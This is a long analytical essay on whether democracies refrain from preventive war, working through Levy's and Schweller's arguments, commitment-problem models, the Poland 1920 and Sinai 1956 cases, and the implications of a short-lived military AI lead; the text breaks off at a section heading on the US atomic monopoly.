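# Regime type, domestic legitimacy and restraint from preventive war

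## Preventive war and why democracies might avoid it

A preventive war is one that a state starts mainly to stop a rival from gaining relative power later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. An old claim in political science is that democracies rarely or never start such wars, and in the early Cold War many scholars and statesmen largely took this for granted. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) recalls President Truman's dismissal of preventive wars as "weapons of dictators". The political scientist Scott Silverstone presented the 2003 Iraq war as what would be the first preventive war fought by a democracy.

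Explanations of why democracies hold back from preventive war usually focus on public opinion, law and allies. All of these can hurt the leaders who order an attack, in addition to the harm from the fighting itself. This matters for artificial intelligence because one actor's AI systems could be well ahead of all rivals' for a period and give it a military advantage. Such an AI lead may be short, so whoever holds it has a reason to use it before it ends. Whether anything would stop them depends partly on whom they answer to.

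### What counts as preventive war

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines the term narrowly as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power, whether under way or expected. Leaders reason that war is "better now than later" because they expect their side to weaken against a rival, fear the demands or the war that may follow, and would rather fight while the odds are good. This motive matters more than whatever issue the two sides are disputing.

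Other writers define preventive war more broadly. Levy cites Jonathan Renshon, who counts action against any grave threat to national security, including loss of prestige, and the historian Paul Schroeder, who adds wars to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy objects that these definitions group too many things together. The objection has some force here, because a broader definition makes it easier to find a democracy that started a preventive war, but makes that finding less informative about how democracies respond to power shifts.

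Preemption means attacking first because the attacker believes that the other side is about to attack. In a preventive war, the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the model case of preemption and Israel's raid on the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak in 1981 as the classic example of a preventive attack. Levy adds that preemptors would rather have no war but think they have no choice, whereas preventers want a war in the short term, though they may want the enemy to start it. On the account Levy follows, German leaders in 1914 meant to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

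Osirak was also a preventive strike, a limited attack with a preventive motive, usually on one facility or programme. A leader considering a strike must weigh how the target will respond, how much of its capability the strike will destroy, and how soon the target could rebuild. Levy notes that if rebuilding takes only a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk. A strike can also grow into a full war if the target hits back, so the leader must consider the harm from that war too.

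Levy's definition of preventive war excludes covert action, in which a government acts abroad but intends its role to stay hidden or deniable. He lists covert action with alliances and arms build-ups as another way of resisting decline. A democracy could therefore have started no preventive wars and still have done a good deal in secret with the same aim.

Levy also warns against treating preventive war as a type of war, because prevention is a motive and most wars have several causes. The label would fit a war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, but he can think of no such case. He thinks the label is misleading when the motive was necessary but other conditions were too, as in Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy (1987) had already argued for treating the motive as a contributory cause, and had pointed out that a government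 may present a plainly aggressive war as preventive. He still uses the term as shorthand for a strategy or for a war in which prevention was the primary cause.

The claim that democracies avoid preventive war is hard to test because states often go to war for several reasons at once. Evidence that a democracy's leaders discussed preventive reasons for a war does not refute the claim. But its defenders cannot dismiss apparent counterexamples by showing that they had other causes, since the preventive wars of autocracies had other causes as well.

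### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so some division of the stakes would normally leave both sides better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* lists reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, which in preventive war means that a rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can make bargaining break down in this way even when neither side has secrets from the other.

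A two-period example is enough to see how. Two sides contest a prize worth 100 in each period. The leading side (the leader, for short) would win a war with probability 0.9 now but only 0.3 later. A war costs each side 10, and a war fought now settles who holds the prize in both periods. If the leader fights now, it can expect 90 in each period, less the cost of the war:

90 + 90 − 10 = 170.

Suppose it keeps the peace instead. The most it can have in the first period is the whole prize, 100. By the second period the rival is the stronger side. The rival could then fight and expect 70 − 10 = 60, so it will settle for nothing less than 60, and the leader can keep at most 40. Peace is worth at most

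100 + 40 = 140,

and the leader attacks.

The attack is wasteful because war leaves the two sides with a total of 180, while peace would leave 200. The weaker side expects only 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 from a war now, so it would be willing to promise to take just 30 in the second period and let the leader have 70. That would bring the leader's total to 170 and remove its reason to fight. But when the second period arrives, the rival can get 60 by breaking its promise, and nobody can stop it. Both sides can foresee this, and better intelligence would not help because neither has misjudged anything.

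The model can also include a political penalty, k, which is what leaders themselves lose through voters, legislatures, courts or allies if they attack, apart from the losses of the fighting. An attack is then worth 170 − k, and the leader attacks only if k is below 30. If k is 40, an attack is worth 130 and the leader chooses peace. If k is 20, it is worth 150 and the leader attacks.

Secrecy alone can reverse the decision in the example. Suppose the leader faces the political penalty only if people find out who was responsible, and puts the chance of that at one half. The expected penalty, k, then falls from 40 to 20, and the leader chooses to attack. Any chance of exposure below three in four would have the same effect, as long as people do not punish the concealment on top of the attack. Because a full-scale war is hard to hide, secrecy is better suited to a limited strike or sabotage.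 RAND made a similar judgement in 2006: the obstacles to another large war after Iraq applied far less to small operations, especially covert ones.

How much political cost it takes to keep the peace depends on how far the leader expects to fall. Keeping every other number the same:

| Leader's chance of winning later | Most it can get from peace | Attacks only if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 170 | 0 (no attack) |
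| 0.5 | 160 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 30 |
| 0 | 110 | 60 |

### A brief lead as a kind of decline

The literature on preventive war treats decline as relative. Levy's 1987 article states explicitly that a state whose capabilities are growing may have a preventive incentive if its adversary is growing faster. An AI frontrunner that expects rivals to close the gap is in that position, even if its systems are improving every month. Its chance of winning is high today and will be lower later, and rivals cannot credibly promise to behave as if they were still behind once they catch up.

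The table gives some reason to be cautious about this argument. If rivals merely catch up, so that the frontrunner's later chance of winning is 0.5, a political cost of 10 is enough to keep the peace. The pressure becomes severe only if the frontrunner expects rivals to overtake it, perhaps because they have more industry to put behind the same technology. The example also assumes that an AI lead gives a 0.9 chance of winning a war, which is a guess about weapons and defences that nobody has tested against a major power.

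Levy hypothesizes that the preventive motive is stronger when a power shift is larger and when it is permanent rather than temporary. Speed probably matters too, because leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise take the pace of its rise as a clue, and a rapid shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Even a limited shift can be enough if it carries the rival across an important threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AI fits the hypotheses about speed and thresholds rather well, but it fits the one about permanence less clearly, because a company or government that expects to retake the lead with its next model has less reason to panic about losing it.

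The motive for preventive war is also stronger when leaders expect the rival to exploit its strength, because of an old rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute, and weaker when they have other ways of securing themselves. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a preventive war. The number of powers may also matter. Levy, drawing on Dale Copeland, expects preventive strategies to be more common where two powers dominate, because a declining state among several can look for allies and has to worry that a war will weaken it against the others.

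The motive for preventive war is stronger when a state has a good chance of winning now with few losses, which is why weaker states rarely act on it. But according to the 1987 article, a state with an enormous advantage over a growing but still weak opponent has less incentive to attack, because its position is not under immediate threat. An AI frontrunner would have the strongest motive when it could still win but had begun to see its lead shrink.

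States that are behind in AI can have a preventive motive too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and finds a significant risk of war in that period. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Levy's terms an attack to stop a rival's programme from maturing would be preventive unless the rival were about to use it. Levy's earlier article says that both sides can have preventive motives at once if at least one has misread the military balance or its trend, or if they measure power differently. Both seem easy mistakes to make about AI.

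### Where the political cost might come from

Regime type means how rulers are chosen and checked, here chiefly whether they face free elections, independent institutions and a free press. Levy thinks Randall Schweller went too far in concluding that democracies never fight preventive wars. He finds the weaker claim, that democratic leaders are more constrained than others, plausible but in need of testing. In the example, this weaker claim means that k is higher in a democracy.

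Voters can restrain leaders from starting a war because they bear much of the burden and can remove those responsible. Levy reports strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. But fear of defeat restrains leaders least when their side's lead is largest. In the example, the leading side loses the war only one time in ten. If voters punished only defeat, its leader would have to value staying in office at 300 to bring k up to 30, while the whole prize over both periods is worth 200. Some politicians may well value office that highly, but a robust restraint needs voters who object to the attack even if it succeeds.

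The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought Americans would object to preventive war. In a 1959 passage that Levy quotes, he argued that war was generally unpopular with them, that they would support really bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and that a new rise in an adversary's capability would not frighten them enough. This is a claim about domestic legitimacy, which means that citizens and institutions accept a decision to use force as rightful and properly made. Part of the resistance may come from a moral belief that striking first is wrong or is not something a democratic people does. However, Levy notes that American attitudes to preventive war have varied over time, so a leader cannot treat the norm against it as fixed.

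Silverstone has applied the point to 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland and Britain and France did nothing. As Levy summarises the argument, leaders in both countries feared that even a successful preventive war would undermine domestic unity and leave an unstable, illegitimate order. Levy considers the argument important but says it needs more evidence. In his own work with Norrin Ripsman, he explains British policy mainly by ministers' expectation that the shift in Germany's favour would be temporary. Both explanations fit the absence of war in 1936, a difficulty that recurs in cases of restraint.

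Brodie's second argument was that a willingness to gamble now, at unlimited stakes, for a speculative long-term gain is "normally most uncharacteristic of politicians" (1973). Elected leaders face the political penalty for a war fought today but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. In the example, suppose a leader expects to be out of office by the second period and gives it only a fraction w of the weight of the first. Fighting is then worth 80 + 90w and peace 100 + 40w, so the leader prefers to fight only if w is above 0.4. If w is lower, the leader keeps the peace even when war carries no political penalty.

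This restraint depends on leaders being short-sighted, and it works only if decline is slow. If an AI lead lasts eighteen months, the president or prime minister who chooses not to use it will probably still be in office when it ends, with no successor to leave the problem to, so w moves towards 1.

Legislatures can withhold money or authority for a war. Levy's 1987 article gives an example from imperial Germany, which was not a full democracy. Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg told his generals that Russia must mobilise first, partly because he believed that the Social Democrats would vote war credits only for a defensive war. The legislature thus made aggression politically harder, and the government responded by arranging for the war to look defensive. A legislature can punish an attack only if it can tell who attacked, so it needs information as much as constitutional power. Courts depend on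 information too. RAND raised the possibility that the International Criminal Court might try American officials and soldiers for their part in an illegal attack.

Allies matter most when the attacker needs something from them, such as bases or permission to fly over their territory. The historian Alfred Vagts, whom Levy quotes, thought that coalitions could not easily undertake preventive wars, which were "essentially wars of a single autocratic power acting alone" or dominating its partners. RAND expected preventive attacks to attract less foreign support than defensive operations, and pointed to long-range and sea-based forces as a way to operate with little cooperation. If an attacker does not need foreign airfields, its allies can do little more than disapprove.

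Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Under the traditional standard, a state may strike before an attack occurs only if it is certain or nearly certain that the attack is imminent. This standard can permit preemption but rules out preventive war unless the Security Council authorises it.

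According to RAND, leaders care about legality mostly for political reasons, because it affects whether others see an attack as legitimate and therefore what consequences the attacker will face. RAND also described a proposal, not widely accepted at the time, to loosen the legal standard by permitting an attack when the attacker is about to lose its ability to forestall the threat. A frontrunner with a shrinking lead could claim to meet that condition almost by definition.

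Autocrats also show restraint. Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", blocked his generals' demands for one several times. After he left office in 1890, the German military gradually became dominant, and by 1914 it was pressing much harder for preventive war. Much the same regime produced both results, depending on whether a sceptical civilian was in control. Comparing democracies with autocracies can miss this variation.

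### Gambling to avoid a loss

Levy doubts that politicians are as averse to gambling as Brodie supposed. Preventive war is a gamble, but so is doing nothing while a rival grows stronger, and leaders in a crisis often conclude that all their options are bad. Research in psychology and behavioural economics indicates that people in that frame of mind take risks they would otherwise refuse. They generally choose a gamble over a certain loss, even when the gamble's expected loss is somewhat worse (by 20 to 30 per cent in the typical experiments Levy described in 1987). People also discount future gains more steeply than future losses, so later decline weighs more heavily on a decision today. Levy's example is Japan's leaders, who faced a bleak future in 1941 and attacked a stronger United States.

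The same findings imply that a rising side should be cautious and wait because its gain is nearly certain, so the risk of preventive war comes from the side that stands to lose.

In the two-period example, this makes the political cost a less reliable restraint. A leader who has come to regard the whole prize, 100 in each period, as normal would see peace as a loss of 60. With k at 40, an attack means an expected loss of 70, about 17 per cent worse, which is well inside the range where experimental subjects still chose to gamble. The analogy is loose, because the loss under peace is not certain either: the rival may falter or prove less threatening than feared. But the psychology does not depend on how a leader came to power, and an elected leader who feels entitled to a lead might risk an attack at a political cost that would have stopped a leader without that sense of entitlement.

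## Schweller's survey of power shifts and its critics

The political scientist Randall Schweller made the strongest version of the claim in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992). He reasoned that if states strictly followed the logic of power politics, a dominant state in decline would attack its rising challenger as a long-term precaution. Only some power shifts have led to war, however, and Schweller attributed the difference to the declining state's type of regime. He argued that authoritarian states in decline have preferred preventive war, whereas "no democracy has ever initiated such a war."

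Other researchers had already found that democracies rarely or never fight each other. Schweller's claim also covers democracies whose challengers are dictatorships. Peace between two democracies might come from mutual trust or, as Melvin Small and J. David Singer suggested, from how few democracies have shared a border since 1816. Neither would keep a democracy from attacking a dictatorship it feared, so in those cases the restraint would have to come from inside the declining democracy.

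Schweller predicted a declining state's strategy from its own regime and its challenger's:

| Declining state | Rising challenger | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Either | Preventive war |
| Democratic | Democratic | Accommodation |
| Democratic | Authoritarian | Defensive alliances, or building up its own strength |

Schweller's prediction is stricter for democracies than for authoritarian states. He acknowledged that authoritarian states do not always attack. France, for example, stayed out of the Austro-Prussian War in 1866, although the winner stood to unite Germany. He allowed no exceptions for democracies, so a single good counterexample would refute him, which makes it important to define what counts as one.

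Schweller gave several reasons for expecting democracies to refrain from preventive war. He cited voter pressure, quoting the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who told the House of Commons that campaigning for rearmament in 1935 would have guaranteed defeat in the election. A government that fears losing votes over rearmament is unlikely to seek public support for a preventive war. Schweller also cited moral objections, quoting the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who called preventive war "abhorrent to democratic public opinion". For the legal constraint, he quoted the Nuremberg tribunal, which accepted preventive action on foreign soil only when there was an "instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defense".

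These reasons lead to different predictions about wars expected to bring few casualties and little extra tax. Voters who dislike casualties and taxes may accept such a war, while voters who think preventive war is wrong should still object. Schweller's evidence cannot separate the two motives well, because he looked mainly at situations in which a war would have meant heavy casualties or taxes.

### How Schweller chose his cases

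Schweller tested his model on historical survey data and several detailed case studies. He counted a state as democratic if its citizens had political freedom, legal rights and a market economy with private property. One definition he consulted, by Michael Doyle, required that at least 30 per cent of men could vote and that women gained the vote within a generation of first demanding it. The legal and market conditions changed none of his classifications, because every politically free state in the study also met them, so he did not use them to exclude any democracy that didn't fit his model.

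His definition of war probably did more to shape the result. He took it from the Correlates of War project, an academic database that counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project lists 118 international wars from 1816 to 1980, of which 67 were between states and 51 were of other kinds, such as colonial campaigns. Schweller excluded imperialism because an empire's power over a subject territory differs from the relationship between rival states. He also limited the argument by the opponent's strength, writing that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war on "strong but not weak opponents".

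One of the case studies is France in the Rhineland crisis of March 1936. Historians disagree about whether France could still have won a war. Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was already far stronger than France and Britain combined, and that the last chances to stop its recovery had come earlier in the decade. Williamson Murray thinks the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. Schweller recognised that leaders act on the balance of power as they perceive it. But if French leaders expected to lose, that would explain their restraint without any democratic scruples, and the case provides little evidence about regime type.

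Anthony Eden, then the British foreign secretary, later wrote that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to use force over the Rhineland, and that even the most warlike people wanted to go to the Council of the League of Nations, which he thought would not have endorsed force. His account supports Schweller on public opinion, although as a former minister he had some reason to remember the decision as one that everyone shared.

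Schweller also studied the United States from 1945 to 1954, while the Soviet Union was acquiring nuclear weapons, and he discussed Israel. He cited work on the preventive aspects of Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon and noted that military spending averaged 49.8 per cent of the Israeli budget from 1966 to 1975. Setting Israel aside as a democracy living under exceptional danger would limit his claim to democracies that feel fairly safe. That would be a large concession, since fear of a rival is what gives any state a reason for preventive war.

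### What an absence of wars can prove

Suppose that a survey contains *n* power shifts in which the declining state was a democracy, and none of them led to a preventive war. If the true chance of war in each case is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no wars at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that the record leaves open at the 95 per cent level is the one that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

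*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Democratic cases, none leading to war | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Even if democracies started preventive wars in about a quarter of such situations, a sample of ten cases could include none by chance. If the true rate were 10 per cent, ten cases would produce no wars about 35 per cent of the time. It would take 59 cases without a war to rule out a rate above 5 per cent.

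There have been far fewer shifts than that between powerful rivals. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, used a sample of twelve shifts among the great powers from 1860 to 1945, with declining states of every regime type. Even if all twelve declining states had been democracies and none had attacked, the true rate of attack could still have been 22 per cent.

The cases are not really independent either. Britain and France faced the same challenger in 1936, and each was watching the other. The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union in any year from 1945 to 1954, but counting each year as a separate case would enlarge the sample without adding much evidence.

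Schweller also compares democracies with autocracies, so the authoritarian cases matter as much as the democratic ones. In a hypothetical survey of ten power shifts with a declining democracy and ten with a declining autocracy, if three wars occurred and regime type made no difference, the chance that autocracies started all three would be about 11 per cent. With four wars, the chance that they started all four would be about 4 per cent. A small survey can therefore give reasonable evidence that autocracies attack more often, but much weaker evidence that democracies never attack.

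Researchers have argued at length over individual wars because reclassifying a single case would change the numbers a good deal. If one of the ten democracies turned out to have started a preventive war, the observed rate would rise from zero to 10 per cent, and the highest rate consistent with the record would rise from 26 to 39 per cent.

### Weak rivals and small attacks

The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths excludes nearly all preventive strikes from a list of wars, whatever they reveal about democratic restraint. One example is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, which the BESA Center (2024), an Israeli research institute, places "well below the threshold of war".

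The Osirak raid did hurt Israel diplomatically. The Reagan administration supported a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning the raid, according to The National Interest's *Preventive Wars*. But this did not deter Israel from bombing a suspected nuclear facility in Syria in 2007, under a different prime minister.

Leaving out weak opponents has a larger effect on the claim. Schweller reasoned that war against a strong state brings heavy losses, which fall on voters. By the same reasoning, democracies should show less restraint when the opponent is weak, and there is some evidence that they do. In a debate published as Ball, Reiter and colleagues (2011), *Exchange on Democracy and Victory*, the political scientist Dan Reiter reports that democracies become more likely to start conflicts as the balance of power moves in their favour.

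The restriction also fits poorly with the idea of preventive war, because a state that waits until its opponent is comparable has already lost much of its advantage. Iraq in 2003 was far weaker than the United States, so Schweller's restriction could exclude that war from the count too. An AI lead large enough to make every rival militarily weak would put its holder outside the cases in which Schweller expected democracies to refrain from preventive war.

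### Poland in 1920

Reiter's debate with another political scientist, Michael Desch, was about why democracies tend to win their wars, but it includes a case that is awkward for Schweller. In April 1920 Poland invaded Ukraine with some 52,000 soldiers and fought Soviet Russia. According to Reiter, the Poles feared that a peace treaty would leave the Soviet army intact as it was finishing off its enemies in the Russian Civil War, and that the Soviets would then grow stronger and eventually attack. Polish intelligence reported that the Soviets had increased their forces in the west fivefold between January and April. Reiter compares the situation to the commitment problem.

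Poland's opponent was not weak, and the fighting caused well over 1,000 deaths. It is harder to decide whether Poland was a democracy. Reiter says it was, because Poles had elected a parliament, the Sejm, in January 1919, and it could dismiss ministers. The Sejm's foreign affairs committee approved the military alliance with Ukraine that preceded the invasion. When the war went badly that summer, a new defence council reduced the power of the head of state, Józef Piłsudski.

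Desch thinks Poland had the forms of democracy without much of the substance. Piłsudski was first appointed to power rather than freely elected, and he largely ran foreign policy and the army himself. The constitution in force had about 250 words. In 1919 he kept advancing even though most of the Sejm wanted peace. Desch also doubts that Poland clearly started the war, since Polish and Soviet forces had been fighting for more than a year over territory left by the retreating Germans.

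Desch doubts that democracy restrains states from preventive war, yet his account of Poland gives Schweller's defenders their best argument. If Piłsudski was effectively unconstrained, they can say the invasion was not a democratic decision. But if a state stops counting as a democracy whenever its leader decides on war without much consultation, then "democracies never start preventive wars" becomes close to true by definition. A better reading is that Poland's elections and free parliament did not stop a preventive attack, but that a democracy barely eighteen months old is weak evidence about established ones.

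### How Israel came to attack Egypt in 1956

Israel's Sinai campaign is a harder case for Schweller, since few dispute that Israel was a democracy or that it attacked first. In March 1955 the defence minister, David Ben-Gurion, proposed seizing the Gaza Strip from Egypt, but Prime Minister Moshe Sharett refused. Elections in July strengthened the nationalist right and brought the more hawkish Ben-Gurion back as prime minister.

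In September 1955 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt announced a very large purchase of arms from Czechoslovakia. The Israeli chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, wanted to invade at once, before Egypt could use them. Ben-Gurion did not support an immediate invasion, but he did support using force to open the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port. The cabinet rejected even this. In January 1956 Ben-Gurion raised the possibility of a preventive attack on Sinai before the Czech arms arrived, and opponents in the cabinet stopped him again.

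Israel meanwhile looked for weapons of its own. Levy reports that the preventive motive grew stronger because Israeli leaders believed a "second round" of war with the Arabs was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. When the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, discussed the Czech deal in October 1955, many of those who called for action wanted better weapons more than an immediate war.

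The search for arms succeeded in July 1956, when a large, secret shipment arrived from France. If the lack of arms had been the main reason to attack, this should have made war less likely. But by then France and Britain had their own quarrel with Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal that month, and they suggested a joint attack. Under the secret plan, Israel would invade Sinai and Gaza, and France and Britain would use the fighting as a pretext to land troops and seize the canal.

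Desch reports that only ten Israeli civilians had heard of the operation before 25 October. Ben-Gurion took it to the cabinet on 28 October, the night before the attack, and the ministers approved it. Other opposition leaders heard about it after the vote. Golani (2010) recounts in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* that Israel attacked Egyptian forces in Sinai on 29 October, and that the British and French air forces joined in.

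The Israeli army quickly captured Gaza and Sinai, but the United States then forced Israel to withdraw and made Britain and France leave as well. This was a serious political penalty from an ally, but it came too late to prevent the war. Israel's plan had depended on partners who wanted the attack, and the United States could not veto it beforehand because the plan was kept secret.

### Was prevention the main cause?

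Levy and Gochal (2001), in *Democracy and Preventive War*, used the Sinai campaign to test the link between democracy and preventive war. The dates support Levy's view that the preventive motive was necessary but not sufficient for the war. Dayan and Ben-Gurion had the motive by the autumn of 1955, yet Israel did not attack for another year. The main changes during that year were the supply of French arms and the offer of two powerful partners.

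Some historians give prevention a larger role in explaining the war. In his history of the campaign, reviewed in Middle East Quarterly, Mordechai Bar-On traces the war's origins to the Czech deal and describes how it alarmed Israeli officers. On this view, Israel attacked in response to the shift in power that the deal had begun, even though it needed French and British help to do so.

*Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (2009), a study of archival records, complicates this story. Czechoslovak and Soviet reports show that the Egyptian army was having serious trouble absorbing its new weapons. Even after the arms deal, Israeli military intelligence judged that Egypt was no match for Israel. This is strong evidence against reading the campaign as preemption, but weaker evidence against a preventive motive, since a state planning a preventive war wants to attack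 while its opponent is still weaker. The findings also suggest that Egypt's rise was slower, and less frightening to the experts, than the public alarm implied.

*The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) gives Israel's domestic reasons for war as much weight as the foreign ones. Mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had caused a severe economic crisis, and a coalition for war grew out of it between 1953 and 1956. Ben-Gurion, the bosses of his Mapai party and the army had different interests, but each saw a war with Israel's neighbours as a way to advance them. If this is right, domestic politics pushed a democracy towards war, which Schweller's model does not allow for.

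The planners may have wanted to do more than stop Egypt's rearmament. Desch describes the war as one of conquest meant to bring down Nasser, and a historical essay in Quillette (2026) places it among three wars that Israel planned to rearrange the region. Removing Nasser could itself have been preventive, since a friendlier Egyptian government would have made the new weapons less dangerous, but taking territory is harder to explain as prevention.

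Prevention was probably Israel's main motive for considering war in 1955 and one of several by October 1956. That is enough to count against the claim that democracies never wage preventive war, because the preventive wars of authoritarian states also had mixed motives.

Schweller's defenders could say that Egypt falls outside his claim because it was a weak opponent. Israeli intelligence would have agreed that the Egyptian army was weak in 1956. But Israeli leaders were worried about Egypt's much larger population and its new supplier of modern arms. If we measure only the army in the field, almost any well-timed preventive war will appear to have had a weak target.

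### Did democracy restrain Ben-Gurion?

Reiter and Desch agree on most of the facts about 1956 but draw opposite conclusions. Reiter argues that elected leaders start wars only when they are confident of winning, because voters punish defeat, and that open debate gives them better information about their chances. He thinks Israel fits this theory. The cabinet several times refused to attack when conditions were worse, and it approved the operation once Israel had arms and allies. The war was popular, and every opposition party except the Communists supported it.

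Desch gives more weight to how the decision was made. After the cabinet said no, Ben-Gurion went ahead in secret and returned to the cabinet when it was too late to stop. Military censorship limited public debate about defence. Leaders spoke publicly of a second Holocaust while Ben-Gurion and Dayan were privately confident of a quick victory, so they had partly created the public support that Reiter cites. The Israel scholar Michael Brecher concluded that Ben-Gurion "totally ignored Israel's political structure" in the Suez decisions.

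This disagreement stems from another about what would count as evidence. Desch borrows a standard from Sebastian Rosato, a critic of democratic peace theories, who argues that the causes a theory describes must be at work in actual decisions, and that a correlation between democracy and some outcome is not enough. If voters and legislators are supposed to restrain leaders, historians should be able to find evidence that they did. By this standard, a cabinet vote on the eve of an invasion is very weak evidence.

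Reiter answers that his theory never required open debate. A leader who plans an ordinary war in secret still knows that everyone will find out once it begins, and that voters will punish a defeat. Secrecy may also be necessary for a surprise attack to succeed. But he concedes that secrecy gives fewer people the chance to point out a bad idea.

This reply works better for Reiter's theory than for Schweller's. Fear of defeat can still restrain a leader who plans in secret, but it does little to stop one who expects to win. People who object to the attack itself can restrain him only if they hear of it in time. Ben-Gurion's cabinet restrained him in 1955 and January 1956, when ministers could discuss his proposals and reject them. By October he had left them little chance to do so.

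It is less clear that an informed cabinet would have refused in October. Guerrilla raids from Gaza and Sinai had been making Israeli opinion more belligerent since 1955. *Davar*, the moderate newspaper of the labour movement, argued for preventive war, as did the head of a centrist party. Reiter points out that the sources do not show Ben-Gurion expected the war to be unpopular. He may have been hiding the plan mainly from Egypt and only incidentally from his own ministers.

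The two also disagree about whether the war achieved its aim. Reiter lists lasting gains: UN peacekeepers in Sinai, access to the sea through Eilat and a steady supply of French munitions. Desch cites the historian Nadav Safran, who thought the campaign delayed Egypt's armament by only about a year. If Safran is right, the campaign worked poorly as a preventive war, even though Israel's army won easily and the country benefited in other ways.

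### What the statistical studies add

There are few power shifts to study, and larger datasets of wars have a similar problem because democracies have started few of them. Desch counts sixteen in a set of 197 observations going back to 1815. He thinks the coders wrongly named a democracy as the attacker in six of them, and he finds that the decisions in six of the other ten do not match Reiter's account. Removing five of the doubtful cases makes the link between democracy, starting a war and winning it statistically insignificant. Reiter replies that many other studies support his view, including work showing that democracies fight shorter wars and tend to win the crises they start.

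These studies do not test Schweller's claim directly, because they do not separate preventive wars from other wars. They do bear on the mechanism, but the evidence on it is also disputed. Reiter cites Hein Goemans's finding that elected leaders who lose wars run a higher risk of being forced from office illegally, which is often followed by prison, exile or death. Desch cites the same article, in which Goemans warns that his results cast doubt on a simple version of Reiter's argument.

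*Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, by Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, takes a different approach, in which voters can push for war as well as against it. In their model, the leader of a full democracy loses the typical voter's support by attacking a country that is not hostile, but leaders of both full and limited democracies may lose power if they fail to stand up to a threat. Using data on conflicts from 1816 to 2000, the three economists found that limited democracies were the most aggressive regimes, so becoming somewhat more democratic does not always make a state more peaceful.

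In the earlier two-period example, this means the political penalty *k* can be negative. Suppose the leading side expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.6. When *k* is zero, an attack and peace are both worth 170. If voters reward toughness, so that *k* is −10, an attack is worth 180 and the leader chooses war. Something like this happened in Israel in May 1967, when newspapers criticized Prime Minister Levi Eshkol as weak for trying to avoid a war.

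Americans do not uniformly oppose preventive war either. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports that most Americans rejected the general principle in polls around the time of the Iraq war, but support rose sharply when the question described a specific threat. In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), Levy pointed out that American leaders had used public fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a main argument for war in 1991 and 2003. Both findings suggest that public fear can make it easier to win support for preventive war.

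Lee explains why some power shifts lead to war without reference to elections. He argues that a declining state is likely to fight if its army plans to win by manoeuvre, and likely to accept the shift if it plans to win by attrition. Manoeuvre offers a quick victory, which makes attacking now look attractive, while attrition means a long war with heavy losses whenever it begins. Israel is not in Lee's sample, but its rapid advance into Sinai fits his argument well.

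Military strategy could also explain part of the pattern Schweller found. He noted that a preventive war requires an offensive doctrine. If democracies have tended to keep armies suited to defence, they may have stayed out of preventive wars because they lacked the means, and their restraint would weaken if a new technology gave them a quick way to win. But democracies may have defensive armies because of their voters, in which case Lee and Schweller are describing two stages of the same process.

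Power shifts are hard to measure, which weakens any statistical test. Levy criticises studies such as Lemke's from 2003 for reducing power to a single index. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about German air power, and one number would hide that difference. The usual indicators, such as population, industry and the size of armed forces, also change slowly and do not capture a sudden jump in power from an arms deal or a technological breakthrough. A dataset built on them could easily miss the Czech arms sale that alarmed Israel in 1955, and probably an AI breakthrough too.

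Differences between leaders are even harder to measure. Levy thinks that how leaders weigh the risks of war against the risks of decline often depends on their personalities and beliefs about the world. Israel had the same political institutions in March 1955, when Sharett refused to seize Gaza, and in October 1956, when Ben-Gurion presented his cabinet with a war. A study that compared only regime types would miss the difference between the two prime ministers.

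## The United States and the atomic bomb, 1942–1964

American institutions changed little between 1942 and 1964, but the number of people who could object to the use of an atomic bomb changed greatly. The government built the weapon in secret, revealed it at Hiroshima in August 1945, and held a monopoly for four years, after which its lead over the Soviet Union shrank. By the early 1960s China, a much weaker rival, was also approaching its first nuclear test. Officials proposed preventive attacks on both countries, but no president ordered one.

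The United States was already at war with Japan when it bombed Hiroshima, so the attack was not preventive. But the years of secrecy about the bomb show which restraints can work when very few people know about a lead.

### Who knew before Hiroshima

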